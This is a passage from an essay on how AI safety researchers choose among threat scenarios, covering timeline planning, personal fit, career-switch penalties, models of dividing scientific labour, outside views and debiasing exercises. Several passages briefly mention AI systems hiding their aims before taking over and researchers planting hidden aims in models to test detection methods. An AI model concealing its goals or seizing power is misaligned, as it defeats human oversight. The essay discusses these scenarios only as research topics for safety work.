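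Her account shows that a person can strongly want to belong, but she remained unconvinced, so it doesn't show that this desire changes beliefs. It was also about AI safety as a whole, not short timelines. Other testimony is more relevant but less detailed. One commenter on *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a forum copy of Forethought's note, had the impression that the field neglects medium and long timelines, "perhaps due to social/systemic biases". *Enough about AI timelines* suggests that people discuss timelines partly because they want to have the right answer, and reports that some have given up projects that had a chance of working. These impressions come from people who already think the field pays too much attention to timelines, or to short ones in particular.

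It is unclear whether too many people work on short timelines. Ord is unsure, Delaney thinks it would be interesting to analyse how the field divides its effort, and the blogger suspects the current division is about right. Researchers can ask themselves whether they would still move to A if nobody would find out which scenario they had worked on. If they wouldn't, they are probably moving for the company or the status.

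### Planning for three dates

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, a forum post, describes newcomers who may be making this mistake. According to the post, many people enter the field, come to believe that AI will arrive soon and probably end in catastrophe, and immediately drop everything to work on projects that might produce results in time. Yet many of them lack the skills or research experience to make much difference that quickly. The writer gives such people advice but doesn't say how many there are, and wrote the post in half an hour after a few hours' thought.

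The post recommends an exercise with four steps. The newcomer writes down how likely she thinks it is that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can) will arrive in 2027, in 2032 and in 2042. She then writes the plan she would follow if she were certain of each date. Next she estimates how much each plan would lower the chance of catastrophe. Finally she multiplies each estimate by the probability of its date and works towards the plan with the highest result. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that makes a quantity as large as possible.)

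The third step is about what this particular person would achieve, so it brings fit back into the calculation. The last step needs care because a plan made for one date may also be useful if AGI arrives on another. The example below uses later dates and invented numbers. The date columns show what a newcomer would achieve with each plan if AGI arrived then.

| Plan | 2028 (30%) | 2033 (40%) | 2043 (30%) | Value on its own date | Value across all dates |
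|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join a project now | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Train for two years, then do research | 0 | 6 | 7 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Take a PhD and build a research group | 0 | 1 | 10 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

If she judges each plan only by its value on the date she made it for, she chooses the PhD. If she considers all three dates for each plan, she should train for two years, because that plan is nearly as good for 2043 and much better for 2033. The post partly allows for this. The "~" in its title means "approximately", and the post advises people who don't want to risk having no impact to consider blending the plans.

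Several people objected in replies to the post. One thought newcomers overestimate how long they need before they can contribute. A few people had done useful work in their first year, though they generally had a background in AI or machine learning, and some respected senior researchers had only a few years' experience. In the example, if the newcomer would achieve 5 on every date by joining a project now, that plan would be worth 5.0, more than either of the other two. The result can therefore depend on a newcomer's guess about how fast she will become useful.

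Another person had often heard aspiring researchers say that they were doing a PhD because they would have no impact if AGI came soon. He thought they underestimated what they could do in that case, especially outside research, such as in policy and outreach. People who already want a PhD have a motive to believe that they would be useless on a short timeline. The bias can also favor urgent work, since people who long to join it have a motive to believe that they would learn quickly.

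A third objected to the dates. He said that someone who thinks AGI will probably arrive within five years learns little from a comparison in which two of the three dates are later than that, and he suggested 2024, 2026 and 2028 instead. The reply was that the original dates reasonably covered the spread of opinion in the community and that people could choose others. They now have to, because one of the original dates, 2027, is next year. But choosing the dates gives people another way to get the answer they want. The PhD looks hopeless if they pick 2028, 2029 and 2030, and joining a project now looks short-sighted if they pick 2030, 2045 and 2060.

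The post also warns people against changing their probabilities to justify a plan they prefer. One reply shows how the temptation could arise. If a researcher would have eight times as much impact in long timelines but thinks short ones are seven times as likely, she should work on long timelines, by a margin of eight to seven. She would then spend every day preparing for a future she doesn't expect, which the reply suggests could be uncomfortable enough to be counterproductive. The easiest way to end the discomfort would be to decide that long timelines are likely after all, in which case a sound choice of work would have biased her beliefs.

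## What changing fields costs, and what specialising is worth

A researcher can be right to leave the work she does best, even without a leverage argument for leaving, because someone else may be free to do it. Suppose that scenarios A and C each need a researcher, and that X and Y would achieve the following. The numbers are invented and already include each scenario's probability and general opportunity.

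| | Working on A | Working on C |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 8 |
| Y | 6 | 1 |

X is better than Y at both A and C, and she is better at A than at C. But if she takes A, Y has to take C, and together they achieve 11. If X takes C and Y takes A, they achieve 14. X gives up only 2 by working on C, while Y would give up 5, so X has a comparative advantage in C and Y has one in A.

Unlike personal fit, comparative advantage depends on what the other available people would give up. Someone who knew only about fit might think that X had neglected her strengths and that Y had overrated his, even though both had chosen well.

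If X and Y could both work on A without getting in each other's way, they would achieve 16, more than the 14 they achieve by splitting up. Splitting up is better only if crowding reduces what Y adds on A from 6 to less than 4, or if leaving C uncovered would be a serious loss in itself.

X also needs to know the probability, q, that someone like Y will take whichever scenario she leaves free. If X stays on A, the expected total is 10 + q, and if she moves to C, it is 8 + 6q, so she should move only if q is above 0.4. Researchers who apply separately to different organisations mostly have to guess q.

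### The pivot penalty

The table also assumes that X could start on C tomorrow and achieve 8, but people who change fields usually lose something at first. In 2025, Ryan Hill, Dashun Wang, Benjamin Jones and colleagues published a study in *Nature* measuring this loss. They analysed 25.8 million scientific papers and 1.7 million US patents. The papers came out between 1970 and 2015 and covered 154 fields, according to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields*.

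To measure how far a researcher had moved, they compared the mix of journals cited in a new paper with the mix its author had cited before. A score of 0 means the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 means no overlap. For example, a researcher who used to cite two journals equally, and now cites one of them and one new journal equally, scores 0.5. For patents, they used technology classes instead of journals.

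They then calculated the share of papers at each distance that were among the 5% most cited in their field and year. If distance made no difference, that share would always be 5%. It was 7.4% for the papers closest to their authors' earlier work and 2.2% for those furthest away. Patents showed a similar decline. This "pivot penalty" appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades.

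People whose research is going badly may be more likely to change fields, which would produce the same pattern even if moving did no harm. So Hill and colleagues also looked at outside events that pushed researchers to move, such as the retraction of another scientist's paper. Scientists who had built on a retracted paper moved further than comparable colleagues, and the impact of their own papers fell. This makes it less likely that the penalty only reflects weak researchers moving, though a retraction also takes away results these scientists relied on, which could hurt their work in any field.

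COVID-19 drew in researchers from every field in 2020, many of whom moved far from their earlier work. COVID-19 papers had so much impact that researchers who moved could still do well on average. But among those papers, impact again fell the further researchers had moved from their previous work. Working on an urgent topic raised everyone's results, while those who already knew something relevant kept an advantage.

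### Changing at the start of a career

Many people who want to work on AI safety are students with little expertise to lose. The best evidence about them comes from *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026), which analysed all 171,347 applications for PhD programmes at a large public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of applications, the applicant wanted to study something other than the subject of their last degree.

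Applicants who changed subject had slightly lower grades, so Xiang and colleagues compared people with similar academic records who had applied to the same programme in the same year. An average-sized change lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15%. A grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale would have about the same effect. Among those who enrolled, the average changer's rate of graduating at any given time was 10.7% lower. If the graduation rate were constant over time, this would add about seven months to a five-year degree.

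Once enrolled, changers published about as much as other students, and other scientists cited them about as often. Changers were no more likely to be in the top fifth of their cohort for citations or, on the study's main measure, for publications. These results give little support to the argument, sometimes made in defence of changing fields, that it leads to worse results on average but more spectacular successes.

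A letter of recommendation from someone in the new field may reduce the admissions penalty by an estimated 74%, though this estimate was not statistically significant on the main measure of distance. If the effect is real, a student moving into interpretability could gain a lot from working for a few months with someone already in the field, who could also tell her whether she is good at it.

For a student, then, changing fields seems to carry a fairly small penalty. However, the two studies measured different outcomes, so one penalty can't be subtracted from the other, and the students who enrolled had already convinced an admissions committee that they could cope.

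### How much of this applies to AI safety

Suppose citations measured value, and a researcher's impact fell by the full factor of 3.4 when she changed scenarios. The move would be worthwhile only if the new scenario's probability times its general opportunity were at least 3.4 times the old one's. By that standard, the invented eightfold drop in the social scientist's fit when he moves from B to A is a harsh assumption, even for a drastic move.

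But citations are a poor measure of how much someone reduces the risk of catastrophe. A test that one AI company uses to catch a dangerous model might get few citations, and a widely cited paper might change nothing. Part of the citation penalty for changing fields may also come from losing a reputation and a professional network. Xiang and colleagues list these, along with expertise, among the explanations that Hill and colleagues' evidence supports. If so, a newcomer's work might be better than its citations suggest. I would not discount the penalty much, though, because safety researchers have to persuade companies and governments, and unknown researchers will find that harder too.

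AI safety is also a young field, so a newcomer has less to catch up on than in an older science, and many of her competitors also came from other fields. This probably makes it easier to move into work on gradual disempowerment (scenario B), which has few established methods to learn. The field's youth helps less in interpretability, which depends on a large body of knowledge about machine learning.

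The COVID-19 papers are the closest precedent for leaving one's field to work on an emergency. They suggest that a move can be worthwhile if the new topic is important enough, but a pandemic draws attention to everything written about it. Citations to a COVID-19 paper in 2020 partly measured how many other people were writing about COVID-19, and an extra researcher usually adds less to a crowded topic.

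AI tools may be making it easier to learn a new field. A social scientist no longer needs three years of programming practice if an AI system can write and debug his code. There is little direct evidence about this. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* reports a study of 41 million papers in which scientists who adopted AI tools published three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations. Some of that difference may be because productive people adopt new tools sooner. The range of topics studied also shrank by nearly 5%, which would be surprising if scientists were mainly using the tools to explore unfamiliar fields.

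Even if AI makes learning much easier, it improves a newcomer's fit for a field only if it helps beginners more than it helps experienced people. Fit is relative to a typical worker in the field, who has the same tools.

Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields* reports that a *Nature* editorial, responding to Hill and colleagues, called for science to encourage researchers to explore new fields. The penalty falls on the researcher who moves, while much of the benefit may go to other people. Xiang and colleagues give the example of physicists who helped found molecular biology. Some philosophers have argued that irrational beliefs can likewise be bad for the researcher who holds them but good for her field.

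### Dividing the work without anyone being wrong

Perhaps nobody should try too hard to remove AI safety researchers' bias towards their own threat scenarios. If they all judged the evidence perfectly, they might all conclude that the same scenario was the most likely and work on it, whereas a field whose members each overrate their own scenario would at least cover several.

In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, went on developing the theory of continental drift. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) thinks geology was better off for this, even if du Toit's choice was unreasonable at the time.

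Kitcher uses an imaginary case to show that what is rational for each scientist can differ from what is rational for the group. Chemists are trying to find the structure of an important molecule, and they can either study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one person the better chance, so everyone uses X-rays. They still haven't found the structure, because only model building would have succeeded.

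In one version of the mathematics, the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the best chance the method could ever have and k measures how quickly extra people bring it closer to that. Each new person therefore adds less than the one before. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed. Suppose there are 100 chemists, p is 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for model building, and k is 0.05. If all 100 use X-rays, they have a 50% chance of finding the structure. If 55 use X-rays and 45 build models, the chance is 74%, which is the best they can do.

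Kitcher then replaces these high-minded chemists with selfish ones who only want a prize for the discovery. Each person's chance of winning is the chance that her method succeeds, divided by the number of people using it. When too many use X-rays, some can improve their chances by switching to building models. With the same numbers, they stop switching when 66 use X-rays and 34 build models. This gives the group a 73% chance of success, almost as high as an ideal planner could achieve.

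Selfish chemists can also get stuck. In another version, a method makes slow progress until it has a critical mass of workers. Suppose each method needs 30 people to reach its full potential, and all 100 chemists are using X-rays. Each has a 0.5% chance of the prize, but anyone who left alone to build models would have only about a 0.1% chance. A laboratory of six that moved together would do slightly better than if it stayed. Kitcher concludes that directors who can take their whole laboratory with them may be useful to science.

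In all of these examples, every chemist, including those who build models, knows that X-rays are the more promising method. They divide the work according to how many people are already using each method, and none of them has to overrate the one she chose. In the product for choosing a scenario, crowding lowers general opportunity, so a researcher with accurate beliefs may already have good reason to work on an unlikely scenario. Kitcher suggests that stubbornness, loyalty and even fraud might sometimes help too, but his calculations don't depend on them.

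### When stubbornness helps a group learn

Two later models deal with belief more directly. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) starts with the history of research on stomach ulcers. Some doctors suspected that bacteria were involved, but in 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients found none in their stomachs. Most researchers dropped the idea until the early 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it and turned out to be right. The false result held research back for so long partly because nearly everyone heard about it and believed it.

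In Zollman's model, researchers repeatedly try whichever of two options they think is better and share their results with some of the others. If everyone sees every result, an early run of bad luck can make the whole group abandon the better option, and they never discover the mistake because nobody tests that option again. Limiting who sees whose results prevents this, and so does giving researchers extreme initial opinions that take a lot of evidence to change. Either measure keeps the researchers disagreeing long enough to test both options fairly, but using both makes the disagreement last indefinitely.

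Gabriel and O’Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, add confirmation bias to a model of this kind. Think of the options as two treatments, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 49.9% of the time. In each round, every researcher tries the treatment she currently prefers 1,000 times. She always accepts her own results, but she accepts a colleague's with probability

λ^t

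where λ is how likely she would have thought those results beforehand and t is the strength of her bias. If she gave them a 5% chance, she accepts them 5% of the time when t is 1, about 22% of the time when t is 0.5, and always when t is 0.

Groups with more of this bias agreed on the better treatment more often, because some researchers went on testing it after others had given up. They also took longer to agree, sometimes much longer. The bias made little difference when the problem was easy. In another version, researchers discarded every result they considered too unlikely. Groups then split into camps that could no longer influence each other, and fewer people ended up with the right belief when the bias was strong.

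These simulations use very simple researchers, and philosophers still disagree about how general the lesson is. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* asks whether temporary diversity determines how efficiently a community finds the best theory. But the explanation is plausible, and it depends on a few assumptions that we can compare with conditions in AI safety research.

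### Whether the assumptions hold

In Zollman's model and in Gabriel and O'Connor's, the better treatment keeps producing evidence in its favour as long as someone tests it. Delay helps because it allows more of this evidence to arrive. Kitcher likewise assumes that chemists recognise a right answer when they see one, and he evaluates the choice between rival theories from a later "time of reckoning". AI safety researchers get hardly any such feedback on which threat scenario is the real one, and the time of reckoning might be the catastrophe itself. Stubbornness could then preserve the disagreement without helping to settle it.

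Gabriel and O'Connor warn that confirmation bias can cause problems when a group needs to agree quickly, as AI safety researchers would if transformative AI were five years away.

The models fit much better when researchers are choosing between methods for the same scenario. Suppose some researchers try to catch deceptive AI by examining its internal workings and others by testing its behaviour. They can plant hidden aims in AI systems and count how many each method finds. A group that drops one method after a few disappointing results could make the same mistake as the ulcer researchers, and a few stubborn members might prevent it.

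Bias also helps only if it happens to spread people across scenarios in useful proportions. The opening section's table gives probabilities of 0.1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.4 for C. Suppose that n people working on the real danger have a 1 − e^(−0.05n) chance of preventing it, and that every researcher can work equally well on any scenario. The table below compares several ways of dividing 100 researchers among the three scenarios.

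| How the field divides | A | B | C | Chance of preventing the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows their training, and most trained for A | 80 | 10 | 10 | 45% |
| Everyone works on the likeliest scenario | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Equal thirds | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 81% |
| Best division | 13 | 46 | 41 | 85% |

In this example, a field where everyone believes in the scenario they trained for does slightly worse than one where everyone works on the same scenario. The bias spreads researchers across all three dangers, but in proportions set by their training, which depends on things like university courses and past funding. If equal numbers had trained for each scenario, the same bias would have been nearly harmless. Differences in fit would narrow the gaps, since people who trained for A would achieve less elsewhere. The actual proportions in AI safety are unknown but probably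 unequal, given the past focus on takeover and misuse that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Money may make this worse. Kitcher's selfish chemists leave a crowded method because they have to share one prize among more people. If funders respond to a fashionable scenario by giving more grants for it, a newcomer's expected share doesn't fall, and she has no such reason to go elsewhere. But fashion may not move established researchers very far. Xiang and colleagues cite evidence that scientists tend to avoid large changes of topic even when substantial grants are available for making them. Fashion probably affects students more, because they have to choose a first topic anyway and lose less by changing.

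### Working on a scenario without believing in it

In Zollman's models and in Gabriel and O'Connor's, researchers always test the option they currently think is better, so the option that looks worse is tested only if someone holds a mistaken or stubborn belief. Real researchers, however, can think B is the most likely danger and still work on A because too few other people do, or because they are unusually good at it. Gabriel and O'Connor accept that science may have better ways to preserve variety than stubbornness, such as funding bodies that deliberately spread money across topics.

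Kitcher considers this distinction between believing a theory and pursuing it. He points out that a scientist who only wants true beliefs for herself has little reason to pursue a theory she thinks is probably false, but pursuing it becomes reasonable if she cares about what the whole community will find out. Most AI safety researchers presumably care more about whether someone prevents a catastrophe than about whether they personally picked the right threat scenario, so this condition seems easier to meet in AI safety than in chemistry.

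It may still be hard to spend years on something one considers unlikely. Du Toit might have given up if he had thought continental drift had a one in ten chance of being true, so in his case overconfidence may have kept useful work going. But a geologist whose theory is false has little to show for his career, whereas a one in ten chance of human extinction is a good reason to spend a career trying to prevent it. Some researchers already seem comfortable separating how likely a threat is from whether to work on it, including the two experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* who chose a focus regardless of its likelihood.

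An interpretability researcher who overestimates the likelihood of scenario A can also mislead people who adopt her estimate. If she works on A while openly saying that it is only 10% likely, the field gets the same research from her and a better estimate. She can also change her plans more easily when more people start working on A, since she chose it partly because few people were working on it.

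Funders could make such honesty easier. A funder that wants work done on an unlikely scenario can announce that it will fund a set amount of that work and judge applicants by what they could contribute. Applicants would then have less reason to argue that the scenario is the greatest danger, and would be less likely to talk themselves into believing it.

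## Outside views as a check

An interpretability researcher who suspects that her job has inflated her estimate of scenario A (AI hides its aims, then takes over) can check that estimate against how similar cases turned out, instead of relying only on the arguments that convinced her. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called this taking an outside view in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They argued that people tend to treat each problem as unique, so they forecast from the details of their own plan and neglect the statistics of earlier plans.

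Their example comes from 1976, when Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to finish a draft. As Kahneman and Lovallo tell it, the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how long similar teams had needed from that stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He thought this team was slightly below average. He had presumably just written down 30 months or less himself, without using the statistics he knew. Nobody disputed his answer, but the team ignored it and finished about eight years later.

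In a retelling for McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman calls the expert's figures a baseline prediction, which is what one would predict about a case knowing only its category. A forecaster can then adjust it for the case's particular features. Planners have adopted the method as "reference class forecasting", where the reference class is the set of comparable cases. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005 as an addition to traditional methods.

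### Checking each factor

People now use "outside view" for estimates based on other people's judgments as well as those based on past cases. Someone choosing a threat scenario needs both kinds, because past cases aren't available for all three factors in the product (probability, general opportunity and personal fit).

Judging fit is the question most like the curriculum example. Suppose the social scientist thinks he could become a good machine learning programmer in two years. He can find out how many people with his background have tried, how many succeeded and how long they took. If he asks only people he meets at AI safety conferences, he will probably miss those who gave up, since they no longer attend. He can also compare how long he expected his last new skill to take with how long it took.

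The interpretability researcher can check her fit in the same way. In the opening section's invented table, her best choice was scenario C (a small group seizes power with AI), at 0.60 against 0.45 for A. But her fit of 0.75 for C was a guess about work she hadn't done. If people like her who moved to C had an average fit of 0.5, C would be worth only 0.4 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.40, and the outside view would support staying with A, the work she already does.

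For general opportunity, she needs people who have nothing to gain from A looking tractable, which rules out her colleagues and probably her funder. But Li's study of grant reviewers suggests that complete outsiders may know too little. As a compromise, specialists in each scenario could list what recent projects achieved, including the failures, and outsiders could judge how much a typical project changed. The same outsiders should judge all three scenarios, because only the ratios between their estimates matter.

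Researchers can't estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones, so they have to rely mostly on pooled opinions. The result depends on who is in the pool, and a plain average can reproduce the bias it was supposed to correct. In an invented example from an earlier section, specialists in scenario A gave it 40% and the other two groups gave it 20%, while scenarios B (gradual loss of human control) and C each got 50% from their own specialists and 30% from everyone else. Suppose a survey reaches 80 specialists in A and 10 in each of the others. If every person counts equally, A comes first with 36%, against 32% each for B and C. If every specialty counts equally, A comes last with 27%, against 37% each for the others.

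The five-scenario poll mentioned in the opening section dates from 2021, before most of today's evidence about AI systems existed, and its medians were too close together to help much in choosing between scenarios. The share given to "other scenarios" is a reminder that A, B and C may not cover everything.

### Exercises for one person

The simplest check she can do on her own is to write down the probabilities of A, B, C and "something else" before she thinks about jobs or projects. She then estimates general opportunity and fit, and multiplies only at the end. This makes it harder for her to adjust a number to avoid an answer she dislikes. After multiplying, she knows how changing each number would affect the result, so she should keep the original version and write down a reason for every later change.

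The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI timelines, tried not to look at its model's results while choosing the inputs for its August 2026 update, though one forecaster had already seen the output of a simpler version. The forecasters acknowledge that they may still have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Another exercise is to imagine having trained in a different field and estimate the probability one would then give a scenario. The philosophical argument about where beliefs come from gives a reason to care about the answer. Suppose the interpretability researcher puts A at 20% but thinks she would have said 10% as a social scientist. She lists what she has learned that she wouldn't have known as a social scientist, such as a particular experiment in which a planted aim survived testing. The items may justify the gap if they would persuade an open-minded social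 scientist, but not if they are mostly things like "I can picture how it would happen".

The weakness of this test is that it relies on her own idea of the other person. She may picture a social scientist as someone who knows less about neural networks and forget that he would know much more about governments. She can check by writing down what she expects social scientists in the field to say about A and then asking a few of them.

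### Arguing the opposite

A researcher can also argue against her own view. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested this approach in two experiments. One was about capital punishment, the
subject of an earlier study in which supporters and opponents found more fault with whichever research they disliked. The experimenters told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. In the other experiment, people tested an impression of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair did.

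Most people already think they are being fair. Asking how they would have judged the opposite result gives them something specific to check. When an interpretability researcher reads that an AI system hid its aims in a test, she can imagine that the same test had found nothing. If she would then have called the test unrealistic, she should make the same complaint now.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found a similar benefit among experts. They studied anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just seen. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it. A researcher whose supervisor once told her that A was 40% likely could list reasons why 40% is too high.

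The opposite case may also need a different structure. Herd's *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* compares two well-known arguments about AI catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for disaster to occur and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5% (later 10%). Nate Soares listed three conditions that must all hold for things to go well, and estimated the chance of disaster at over 90%. Someone with no strong views who gave every item a 50% probability would get a 1.6% chance of disaster from Carlsmith's list (0.5⁶) and 87.5% from Soares's (1 − 0.5³). Herd can make the two structures agree, but says that it takes work. A researcher who has always used one of them should try the other before trusting her estimate.

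### Deciding in advance what would change the choice

The last exercise is to name the evidence that would change her mind before it arrives. Suppose the interpretability researcher puts A at 10% and works on C. She thinks there is a 30% chance that, within a year, independent auditors will find a hidden aim in a released AI system that nobody had planted there. If they do, she will raise A to 17%. Her estimate if they don't is then no longer a free choice, because the two possible results have to average out to what she believes today:

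0.3 × 17% + 0.7 × x = 10%, so x = 7%

If the year passes without such a discovery and she stays at 10%, she has counted only the evidence that could have supported A. The exercise also shows whether the evidence matters for her work, because she should switch to A at 17% but stay with C at 7%.

People can still change how a prediction is measured after they see the result. The AI Futures Project grades the predictions in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario, against what has happened since. Its forecasters report that their biggest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, and they wonder whether they should have picked a better measure. They may be right, but people notice faults in a measure much more easily after their prediction has failed. The forecasters published both the error and their doubt about the measure, so readers can judge for themselves.

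### How well this works

The evidence for these exercises is thin. The experiments on considering the opposite show that people can reduce a bias when someone prompts them to, but not that a researcher will prompt herself, or keep doing so for years about a scenario her salary depends on. Telling people to be objective seems to do little. In the experiment on political arguments that Herd describes, participants with the strongest beliefs still showed biases of 30% to 40% after the experimenters told them to set their feelings aside.

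Herd recommends making the best case for views one doesn't hold, stating probabilities as ranges, and noticing when one decides to stop thinking. His main addition is to pay attention to feelings. He sometimes notices that he doesn't want to engage with an argument, and can often trace this to his feelings about the people who make it or to how much he would have to rethink if it were right. He also suggests being nice to opponents, since people who feel attacked find it harder to change their minds.

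He calls these ideas speculative, can't promise that they are worth the time, and doesn't know how often he catches his own important biases. In his rough calculation of how biases add up, he guesses that a very careful person still has about a third of the usual bias. If the interpretability researcher's job had raised her estimate of A from 10% to 20%, removing two thirds of that error would still leave her at about 13%, which is just enough to make her choose A over C in the table. So when two options are close, even successful debiasing may not lead her to the right one.

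Overcorrecting is possible too. Herd warns that habitually modest readers could become underconfident, though he thinks that most people have the opposite problem.

### Choosing what to compare with

An outside view depends on the comparison behind it, and a motivated person can choose a comparison that favors the conclusion they want. Someone who wants human extinction from AI to look unlikely can point out that no new technology has ever wiped out humanity. Someone who wants it to look likely can treat AI as a new intelligent species and point out what humans have done to other animals. Both arguments are outside views, since they set aside the details of how AI systems work, but they support opposite conclusions.

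When judging her fit, the interpretability researcher can just as easily choose a reference class that supports the answer she wants. If she wants to stay with A, she can compare herself with scientists who made large changes of field, whose papers were much less likely to become highly cited. If she wants to leave, she can compare herself with people who applied the same tools to a neighbouring problem. She could limit this bias by choosing several reference classes before she knows their results and reporting all of them, including one picked by someone who disagrees with her.

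In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), *AI 2027* co-author Daniel Kokotajlo objects to the term itself. He lists things he has heard people call an outside view. Besides reference classes, they include extending trends, averaging several methods, deferring to a large group, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting ideas because they sound weird. Extending trends is also on his list of things people call an "inside view", if it comes with an argument for choosing that trend, and one forecasting model is on both lists.

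Kokotajlo mainly worries that other methods called "outside views" gain credibility from the good reputation of reference classes. A person who says "people in AI safety are biased towards short timelines, so on the outside view I'll add five years" has made up the five years and ignored any biases in the other direction. He had the impression that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class, and he recommends dropping the term and naming the actual method.

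A critical review below the post calls Kokotajlo's advice too absolute. The reviewer finds the distinction useful and would only ask people to say more precisely what they mean. Kokotajlo calls this suggestion very sensible but stands by his original advice. Another reader still uses the terms, but for a broader contrast between looking at patterns and looking at mechanisms.

The criticism is strong when applied to threat scenarios. Kokotajlo opens with someone claiming that people must use outside views to understand the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence) because nobody has ever seen it. He replies that this is backwards, since an outside view would work much better if there had been many such arrivals. Evidence from planning supports checking one's fit against the record of people who switched. It gives much less support to averaging people's guesses about whether scenario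 A is more likely than scenario B. Using such an average means deferring to those people, and its value depends on whether they know anything.

### Two forecasts of the same future

Pooled forecasts do exist for timelines, which affect how much leverage each scenario offers, but the forecasts are far apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. Under its demanding definition, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have excellent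 records on earlier forecasting questions.

The AI Futures Project expects great changes much sooner. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives median dates for an "automated coder" of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for his colleague Eli Lifland. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. By August, the project's forecasts had moved slightly earlier. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

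Some of the gap comes from the questions. Automating programming is easier than outperforming professionals in every office job. The AI Futures forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowdown, whereas the panel forecast what would actually happen. On the other hand, the panel's 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it, the chance by 2050 is only about 40%, and the date by which AGI is more likely than not moves to the late 2050s. (This is a rough calculation, because it combines the medians of two separate questions.)

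In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest. Published summaries can also misstate what the panel was asked. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*, one question had respondents predict what share of panellists would choose a "slow progress" scenario, but the report presented the answer as the probability of slow progress.

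Recent results suggest the panel may be underestimating progress. The 2026 survey asked experts to forecast the longest software tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert, that an AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, one system was measured at 3.1 hours.

The AI Futures Project has erred in the other direction. Its forecasters estimate that events are moving at 70% to 90% of the pace they predicted in *AI 2027*. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts over 18 months and found a similar pattern, in which superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

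A researcher planning around timelines would therefore do better with a wide range that covers both groups' forecasts than with either group's median. But this record is not evidence of who is right on A, B or C, because predicting how fast AI systems improve at programming is a different skill from predicting whether they will deceive people or weaken democracies.

AI systems may soon provide another outside view. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Tests about a year earlier found them significantly worse at conditional questions, such as what would happen to the economy if a certain party won an election, and nobody has yet shown that they have caught up. Choosing a threat scenario depends on this kind of question. AI forecasters also have no careers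 in interpretability to protect, but they have learned about threat scenarios mostly from texts by people who do.

### When the majority is wrong

Averaging opinions might suppress a correct minority view. Suppose nine researchers put A at 10%, and a tenth, who has noticed something the others missed, puts it at 60%. The average is 15%. If she defers to the average and reports only 15%, the next person to average the ten estimates gets 10.5%, which barely reflects what she noticed.

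She can avoid this by giving two numbers. One is what she would believe if she deferred to nobody, which Kokotajlo calls her independent impression. The other is what she believes all things considered, after allowing for other people's opinions. Herd also recommends this because it stops people from counting the same opinion several times, though he says few do it. Surveys could ask for independent impressions before respondents see anyone else's answers. Herd cites a 2011 experiment in which people's estimates got worse after they saw others' guesses.

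Neither number has to determine what she works on. In the table, A becomes the interpretability researcher's best choice at about 13%, so she could accept the group's 15% and still spend her career on A. Even at 10%, A would be the best choice for an otherwise similar researcher whose fit for A was above 2. If the tenth researcher is right, work on A may produce evidence that persuades the other nine.

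Sometimes she may also be entitled to keep her 60% as her considered belief. One reader told Herd that people can reasonably be confident despite strong disagreement among experts if they deeply understand the arguments on every side and can see where those arguments fail. Both agreed that this is much rarer than people think. Before claiming that understanding, the researcher could write out the majority's case against A, ask one of the nine whether they would make the same case, and only then explain what is wrong with it.

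## Advice from peers and advisers as a check

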